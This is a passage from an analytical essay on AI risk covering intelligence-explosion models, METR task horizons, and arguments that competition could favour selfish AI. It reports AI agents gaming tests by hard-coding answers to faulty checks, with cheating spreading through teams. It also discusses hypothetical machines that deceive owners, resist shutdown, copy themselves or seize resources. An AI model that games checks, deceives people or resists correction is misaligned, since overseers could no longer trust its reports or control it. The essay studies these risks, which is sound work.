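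Supercomputers reached the predicted speed only about two years late, but Kurzweil's forecast of what $1,000 would buy failed. A graphics card that sold for about $1,600 in 2023 did about 8 × 10¹³ calculations a second at standard precision, so $1,000 bought about a four-hundredth of what he expected, although the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses narrows the gap considerably. Computing got cheaper exponentially after 2001, as Kurzweil and many engineers expected, but the doubling time stopped shrinking, contrary to the acceleration he had also predicted.

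### Why a past curve proves no future one

Growth is exponential when a quantity keeps doubling in the same length of time. It is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, as happens with rabbits that reach a new country and eventually run out of grass.

It is very hard to tell from the early part of a curve which kind of growth is under way. When a logistic, the standard S-shaped curve, has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, it is exactly 1 per cent below the exponential it started out on, and when it has reached 10 per cent, it is 10 per cent below. Few measurements of technology are accurate enough to show a shortfall of 1 per cent, but by then the quantity has fewer than seven doublings left. Extending the exponential by twenty doublings from that point would overestimate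 the quantity by a factor of about ten thousand.

Kurzweil agreed that any particular technology follows an S-shaped curve, and he expected the shrinking of transistors, the basis of Moore's law, to end by 2019. But he argued that when one method runs out, another takes over. Computing had already passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next. Progress therefore need not end when one technology reaches its limit, but four successful changes of method don't guarantee a fifth. Whether a successor will arrive, and how soon, depends on the details of the technology.

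### When feedback makes progress faster

Economists have a more careful model of research, which allows for the possibility that ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing, and let *R* be research effort. Then:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *R*^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort brings the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 1, it brings the same absolute improvement every year, which is a shrinking percentage as *A* rises. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If λ is lower, some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

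While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* becomes *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is more than 1. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research input doubles. If *r* is below 1, the feedback still helps, but the supply of AI researchers grows too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

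Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | takes about 23 per cent longer | about 30 years | 8 years |
| 1 | takes the same time | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | takes about 13 per cent less | about 5.8 years | 3 months |

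At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years. No real system becomes infinitely efficient, so the equation must fail before then. Still, a small difference in *r* separates progress that slows down from the intelligence explosion Good described. Kurzweil's simple model, in which computers do the research and the research never gets harder, corresponds to *r* = 1, the boundary between the two.

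Nobody has measured *r* for AI research done entirely by AI, because no such research has happened yet. Researchers instead estimate *r* from past progress. If software efficiency and human research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have made estimates on both sides of the boundary, with about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A later Forethought model uses values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, a range that includes both a rapid explosion and a fairly quick slowdown.

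The same model has a second parameter, the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software progress becomes at the moment AI takes over the research, before any feedback. It matters more than you would think from most discussions of *r*. If AI made research eight times faster at the start, the ten doublings at *r* = 0.7 would take under four years instead of the thirty in the table. Every doubling would take longer than the last, but progress would return to its old pace only after software had become a thousand times as efficient. Software could thus improve enormously even if progress slowed from the first day, so refuting the intelligence explosion does not by itself refute the claim that machines will soon be far ahead of people.

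### Chips and coordination

The feedback model leaves out experiments. AI researchers learn most of what they know by training models and looking at the results, which takes chips, and better software doesn't produce more chips. If experiments limit the pace of research, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe such limits with a formula that combines two inputs, here compute *K* and thinking *L*:

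*R* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, research needs both inputs. If both equal 1 today and have equal weight (α = 0.5), even unlimited thinking with the same chips can raise research output only to α^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, this limit is 32 times today's output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure, about 30. But the limit is less than 6 at ρ = −0.4 and about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1. Once research output reaches its limit, the feedback stops, and with β at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last.

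Epoch AI has used this reasoning to argue that a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute held it back. Whether that happens early enough to matter depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute, which nobody knows precisely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline analysis, compute and researchers were good substitutes, which would allow an explosion. Their second analysis took into account that the most useful experiments involve models near the current largest size, and so need more compute as models grow. It found that the two inputs were complements, in which case a limited supply of chips would hold back progress. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle which analysis is right, and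 none of those companies ever had a vast number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation the formula has to describe.

Automated researchers might also need less compute for each discovery if they chose their experiments better than people do. That would ease the bottleneck but not remove it, because even well-chosen experiments take compute to run.

Coordination may be another limit. Epoch AI argues that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" that divides up their work and combines the results. Teams of AI agents are an early example of such technology. In the past, methods of coordination improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers usually mattered more. If the number of AI researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold, coordination could become the bigger constraint.

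### How long a task can AI do?

The most widely watched measurement of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sorts tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, by how long they take a skilled human. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people timed are more like new hires than experienced staff, because they start each task without knowing the project.

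In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and the faster one by nearly 7. By this measure, AI progress has accelerated. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect the faster pace to be temporary. Developers had begun to train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. They could expand this training much faster than their total supply of chips while it used a small share of their computing, but they can't once that share is large.

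Forecasters who expected only a steady trend have been too cautious. In January, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. But the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. An estimate that uncertain couldn't show whether progress was starting to level off, as it would on an S-shaped curve. METR has chosen not to fit such a curve because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

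ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the times people took to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but one plausible kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that scales all the task lengths equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

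In November METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain some of this, because it works best when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check whether a research direction is worth two years of work.

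The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), thinks the benchmark trend is misleading for the same reason. He compares it with figures on how AI performs in daily work at OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's trend gives a leading model in September an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. He also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

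The gap is striking, but it depends partly on the success rate required. Some real tasks fail because the instructions are unclear, the data is missing or the request is impossible. If a tenth of tasks can't be done, a model has to succeed at nearly nine in ten of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, and its horizon will look very short however good it is. Naam's comparison is still good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as a description of a working day. Hong (2026) reached a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* by giving six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

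The idea of exponential improvement also has a problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of extra ability, the way each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller step than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. If so, "AI is improving exponentially" describes the length of tasks AI can complete, and someone who measured ability differently could describe the same models as improving steadily. This objection applies less to the equations for *A*, because the amount of computing needed for a fixed result does have natural units. But those equations then describe efficiency, and they don't show how much more intelligent a thousandfold gain in efficiency would make a machine.

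### AI doing AI research

AI has begun to help improve AI, though people remain part of the process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved complex code for running models. Because a success rate of 46 per cent can double only once more, the percentages will flatten even if the agents keep improving at the same pace.

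AI doesn't necessarily double the speed of research by completing half the tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. Even if AI did 46 per cent of all research work instantly, the remaining work would limit research to about 1.9 times its old pace. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so AI's share of all research work is presumably lower. In an earlier post from September, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", but that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its counts of code and experiments. People still set the priorities and judged which results to follow up.

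The best estimate of the total effect comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR compared progress on well-specified tasks with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On a broad index of benchmark scores, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress at Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI's help.

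METR's conclusion is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed the removals and said that large uncertainty remained even for those who saw everything.

A rougher calculation supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect on total research output under several economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of them implied that each researcher's output had more than doubled. This result depends heavily on the assumption, which may not hold because AI models can produce large amounts of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa notes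 that others at METR disagree.

The feedback model predicts a doubling of speed at an early stage, but a doubling doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Hiring, buying more chips, and the one-off gain from any new tool could also contribute to it. A speed-up that kept growing after the number of people and chips stopped growing would be better evidence, but companies are unlikely to hold both fixed deliberately to test this.

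### Are the returns diminishing too fast?

Research in general has become less productive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of several fields with the number of people working on them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). American research effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s, but productivity growth slowed. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Sceptics cite these findings as a reason to expect AI research to slow too, however many AI researchers there are.

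The figures give a more mixed result when put into the feedback model. An 18-fold increase in chip researchers is a little over four doublings, and over the same decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which makes *r* about 5. A similar calculation for the American economy as a whole gives about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but in chips each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of performance. Bloom and colleagues show that β is above zero almost everywhere, but an intelligence explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. The estimates for AI software are too close to that boundary for the general pattern to settle whether β is smaller than λ there.

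In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against the view that self-improving machines will become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered. Besides the difficulty of finding ideas, he points to bottlenecks and to physical limits on chips and energy. He also examines a premise used by the philosopher David Chalmers, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This amounts to assuming that *r* is at least 1. Thorstad is right that the premise needs an argument, and estimates made since then provide some evidence for it but don't establish it.

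His most original objection is that exponential increases in computing have brought only roughly linear improvement in chess, Go and weather forecasting. If intelligence behaves the same way, even explosive growth in computing power or efficiency might raise it only gradually.

Linear improvement can leave people far behind if it continues past the human level, and nothing in chess made it stop there. Steady gains in Elo rating took engines from the level of a club player to one where they can beat strong masters even when the engine starts without a rook. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential in odds, which is the problem Lewis describes. Thorstad's objection is stronger against predictions of machines millions of times more intelligent than people, if that phrase means anything, than against predictions of machines that reliably outplay them.

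## Would competition among machines favour those that harm people?

A machine that can outsmart people harms them only if something causes it to act against them. According to the selection premise, competition could do this whatever the builders want. Companies and governments will make many different AI systems, and those that attract the most money and computing power will multiply. These may be the ones that put their own spread ahead of human interests.

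### Natural selection without biology

Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about genes, and the theory doesn't need them. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
- **Inheritance:** later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
- **Differences in reproductive success:** some kinds leave more copies than others because of how they differ.

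Where all three hold, the kinds that leave more copies become more common, whether the population consists of finches, languages or car designs.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects variation because an army, an advertiser and a private user want different things from AI, and because a varied team usually makes better decisions than a single system. Inheritance happens when developers build a new system by altering an old one, reuse its design and training data, or imitate a rival. Success differs because customers adopt some systems and drop others. Web browsers already evolve this way. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft's replacement for it uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

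The number of generations matters more than the number of years. A human generation takes decades, while AI systems that redesigned themselves could in principle go through many generations in a day.

Hendrycks is right that AI meets the conditions for evolution, but they are easy to meet. By his own account, musical genres and legal systems meet them too. He answers that AI agents, unlike musical genres, can act by themselves and may one day exist without people. That explains why evolution among AI systems could matter more than evolution among songs, but whether it would be bad for people depends on which traits it favours.

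### Why the survivors might be selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. He lists several traits that would help an AI system spread. It could be useful, or merely seem useful. It could be hard to switch off, perhaps because a company relies on it for daily operations. It could also gain money and influence, which would help with almost any task.

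Companies and armies can create pressure towards selfish machines without wanting them. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will probably earn more. Both companies check their agents' work at first, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking costs money. In Hendrycks's military example, commanders believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, but that holding back while the enemy goes ahead means certain defeat. They may well choose to give the weapons more autonomy.

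Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it would extend to people. Animals often help those who can help them back, but a far more capable machine might get little from people in return. Animals also help relatives who are close enough to justify the sacrifice. (Hendrycks states this rule backwards, but the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion.) A machine's closest relatives would be other machines. Cooperative groups can outcompete quarrelsome ones, but a group of machines might do even better without slow human members. Machines could therefore evolve to cooperate with one another while treating people badly.

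The weakest part of the argument is its very broad definition of selfishness. Hendrycks counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without jobs, even if it has no concept of a human. That definition would also cover the power loom. Competition probably does favour machines that replace workers, but a further argument is needed to show that it favours machines that deceive their owners or resist being switched off, since owners have good reasons to get rid of those.

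### Which way does selection push?

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, but he doesn't work through it. Let *z* measure how much of a trait each system has, and let *w* be the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The first term measures selection. It is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The second term measures transmission, or how far copies differ from their originals. The equation doesn't determine the sign of either term, so a population can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still evolve towards kindness.

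Suppose that 1 per cent of systems have a self-serving trait, such as exaggerating their own results so that people keep using them, and that these systems leave 10 per cent more copies than the rest in each generation. If every copy is exact, the transmission term is zero. The selection term is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 1.001, or about 0.001, so after one generation the trait's share has risen from 1 per cent to only about 1.1 per cent.

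But the growth compounds. The ratio of self-serving systems to others starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. After another 48 generations, 99 per cent of systems are self-serving. Reaching half the population takes about half a century if a generation is a yearly product release, but about seven weeks if it is an automatic overnight update.

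Now suppose that buyers and regulators find some of the self-serving systems in each generation and withdraw them before they leave any copies.

| Self-serving systems withdrawn per generation | Net advantage of the trait | What happens to it, starting from 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 per cent | reaches half the population in 48 generations |
| 5 per cent | 4.5 per cent | reaches half in about 104 generations |
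| 9.1 per cent | none | stays at 1 per cent |
| 13.6 per cent | −5 per cent | falls below 0.1 per cent in 48 generations |

With a 5 per cent disadvantage, self-serving behaviour dies out. In a population of 10,000 systems, the number of self-serving ones would fall from 100 to one after about 90 generations. People do some of the selecting, and in this example catching one self-serving system in seven is enough to eliminate the trait.

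But they must be able to tell which systems are self-serving. If they withdrew 13.6 per cent of all systems at random, both kinds would shrink equally and the trait would keep its 10 per cent advantage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which alignment reduces an AI system's immediate reproduction but people can repair or fund the systems whose behaviour they favour. If people's accuracy in choosing which systems to help falls below a threshold, selection favours no alignment at all, even if the systems can't repair themselves.

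Even accurate inspectors may never eliminate self-serving systems, because new ones can keep appearing. If faulty training made one in every thousand harmless systems self-serving in each generation, the trait would settle at about 2 per cent of the population instead of disappearing. How much that would matter depends on how much damage a single system could do.

### Wolves or dogs?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that Hendrycks changes what he means by natural selection. He shows that AI will evolve in the minimal sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants are kept. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people have killed or refused to breed from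 dogs that attacked them. Butler's machines, which flourished by serving people, evolved in much the same way.

Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents, changes are small and unplanned, and nobody decides who breeds. AI development differs in all these respects. Engineers borrow ideas from rival companies, make large planned changes and decide which systems to release. GPT-4, for example, did not evolve into GPT-5 by copying itself with small changes and competing with other language models in the wild.

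Boudry and Friederich also deny that ruthless competition between companies must make a technology less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. They admit that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand its inner workings much less well. They reply that people bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

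Aviation shows that competition can reward safety, but whether it does depends on who suffers from a failure. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, and the public hears about it. If a company's AI agent quietly cheats its suppliers, the company may profit and buy more agents like it. Buyers strongly favour machines that treat them well, but everyone else has to rely on laws and their enforcement.

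Selective breeding can also produce traits that breeders didn't want. Farmers who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in shared cages often got aggressive hens, because bullying the others was one way to lay more. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. Hendrycks also predicts sycophancy, because people reward machines for telling them what they want to hear. Sycophantic AI is much less frightening than domineering AI, but it already shows that a machine can please its users without serving their interests. A machine that hides its mistakes could succeed in the same way.

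In an appendix, Hendrycks anticipates the domestication reply. He argues that developers usually choose AI systems to keep up with their rivals, not according to their own ideas of what is safe. This answer is good if safety is expensive and customers can't see it, but poor where buyers demand safety or the law requires it of every competitor, since the cautious company then isn't at a disadvantage. The two sides disagree mainly about how markets and regulation will work, which evolutionary theory can't settle.

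Boudry and Friederich also discuss machines that understand how people select them and hide their selfishness. They object that such deception seems to presuppose the selfishness it is meant to explain. But selection needs only a few systems that already have the trait, and training could produce those by accident. Their stronger objection is that for deception to evolve gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. A system that became deceptive all at once would be dangerous, but natural selection wouldn't explain its deception.

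Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would be a grave danger if they became feral, like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates. If AI systems copied themselves without human approval and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the result they would expect is the selfish and power-hungry machines Hendrycks describes, which would resist being reprogrammed or switched off. Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would last even then, because very intelligent machines might plan their own evolution. This is little comfort to people, since the machines would be choosing by their own criteria.

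*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. Researchers gave 20 AI agents slightly different versions of the same instructions for running a service that answers arithmetic questions. When an agent went bankrupt, they replaced it with a new one that had an altered version of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable agents. The agents developed undesirable traits that the experiment had not directly rewarded. Only profit determined which agents left descendants, as in the first row of the table, where people withdraw nothing. The experiment supports the claim that selfish traits can evolve unintentionally, but it can't show how often real buyers would allow this to happen.

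### Systems that copy, train and instruct one another

AI systems increasingly work on other AI systems, and domestication describes some of these arrangements better than others.

An agent that starts several copies of itself to share a large job is literally reproducing. But its owner pays for the computing, and the copies usually end with the job, so no long line of descendants can form. Domestication is a good analogy for this as long as the owner checks what the agent spends. The analogy would fail if an agent could earn its own money and move to computers its owner didn't control.

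Training is a harder case. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AI systems play a growing part in designing their successors, while people, at least at first, decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lines grow. People still make the final choice, but among candidates that AI systems helped to design. If AI systems also write the training data and run the safety tests, a trait could pass through many generations unnoticed, and people's choices would have little effect on it.

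When AI systems instruct one another, a way of behaving can spread among them without any of them reproducing. One system leaves a piece of code or advice, and others adopt it. This can happen even if people have carefully chosen and tested each system individually, much as a bad habit can spread through an office of well-qualified staff.

### Cheating among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how quickly this can happen. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the design and predictions of each. The agents came from six leading models, although one OpenAI model accounted for about four-fifths of them.

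Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer on that test in order to pass.

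When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, and a program labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels to test how much approval mattered. When a note said that auditors had later overturned the approval, 68 per cent of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96 per cent without the note. In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Approval clearly encouraged copying, but the example itself probably mattered too, since it showed agents code that would pass when every honest attempt failed. Warnings helped most when they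 came early. After an honest teammate warned the team, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent cheated if it had already been labelled as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. This gap is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments with planted records, because neighbours may instead have cheated for a shared reason, such as a tempting problem. When the honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent of agents in three rounds. To spread that fast by selection alone, a trait would need an advantage of about 50 per cent per round, five times the advantage in the worked example.

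The experiments did not test selection, because the behaviour of the agents in Vaid's networks changed while the population stayed the same. The models never changed, and no agent left more copies because it had cheated. In the Price equation, all the change belongs to the transmission term. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models the opposite case, pure Darwinian evolution, in which two lines of AI systems keep their behaviour and only their shares of the population change.

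Selection would also need the habit of cheating to last, and it mostly didn't. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. A company could make the habit more durable by training new models on accepted work without checking it. Vaid leaves open whether that would produce lasting misalignment.

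One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see an accepted cheat. Selection acts on such differences between models. A buyer who checks only whether code passes the visible tests will prefer the models that cheat, while one who also runs hidden tests will prefer the honest model.

### Companies and states that replace people

Selection can also act on the organisations that use AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system were hostile or tried to seize power. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI outgrows one that doesn't. A state that automates its army and administration gains an advantage over a state that relies on people. Leaders who refuse to make these changes eventually lose their positions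 to others who will.

The argument depends on why institutions serve people now. People steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people. Pay for labour equals about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies need people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to educate people and to avoid making them too angry. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position, and could also staff its police with AI.

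Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an idea that ruined the people who held it usually declined along with them. But an idea that AI systems pass among themselves could survive even if it ruined the people who believed it.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still afford to live well, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are rich but have little say in what happens, which is roughly what Bales calls disenfranchisement. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

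*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions and give them more effective control over their situation. The post also suggests that people could respond to these problems as they emerge, whereas they might notice a sudden takeover or coup too late. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. A slow process leaves more time to act, but the people with the most reason to act may be losing the means to do so.

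Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and treats people as onlookers. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, demanding rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths rather than all end up in the same condition.

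The criticism is fair, because strikes, boycotts and elections can turn an advantage into a disadvantage, as withdrawals do in the table. But Jedlička admits that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Differences between countries make a single worldwide outcome less likely, but they also create variation for competition to act on. If Europe fell behind militarily because it protected jobs, other governments would learn from its example. States rarely die out, so strict selection among them would be slow, but governments can copy a rival they fear within a few years, much as Vaid's agents copied a cheat that worked.

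Even if every AI system in this scenario obeyed its owner and had a working off switch, a company that used the switch would lose business to one that didn't. Human control of each machine would therefore not be enough to keep people in charge. They would also have to restrain the competition through laws that bind every company, treaties between states, or a single coordinating authority of the kind Bostrom has discussed.

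## Why would a powerful machine act against people at all?

Being able to harm people doesn't give a machine a reason to do it, so the argument has to show a motive as well as power. Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish machines, but only over many generations. According to the motive premise, a single machine could come to act against people even if its builders meant well. The case for this premise starts from the ideas that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals and that very different goals can all give it reasons to gather resources and stay switched on.

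### Intelligence without good intentions

Bostrom claims that a mind of nearly any intelligence could have nearly any goal, an idea known as the orthogonality thesis. If so, a highly intelligent machine could still do monstrous things, though many people expect it to be too wise for that. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program whose goal is to lose. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing, but it never concludes that it ought to win, or that it should give up chess and fight poverty, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good".

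The thesis is about what is possible, and it allows for a benevolent superintelligence as well as a hostile one. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and certain goals might still go together in practice. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the resulting goals are far from random. The thesis means we can't rely on intelligence alone to make a machine safe, but it doesn't show that a hostile machine is likely.

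### Why so many goals make power useful

An instrumental goal is one that a person or machine pursues for the sake of something else, as most people want money for what it buys. Instrumental convergence is the claim that machines with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. Bostrom's list of these shared goals includes survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to count grains of sand will both fail if someone switches them off too early.

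Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. Hiders earned points for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned points for using the blocks and ramps around them, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room, which helped them only by keeping it from the seekers. The designers didn't discourage this behavior, so the experiment shows how a tendency to seize resources can arise but not how hard it would be to train away.

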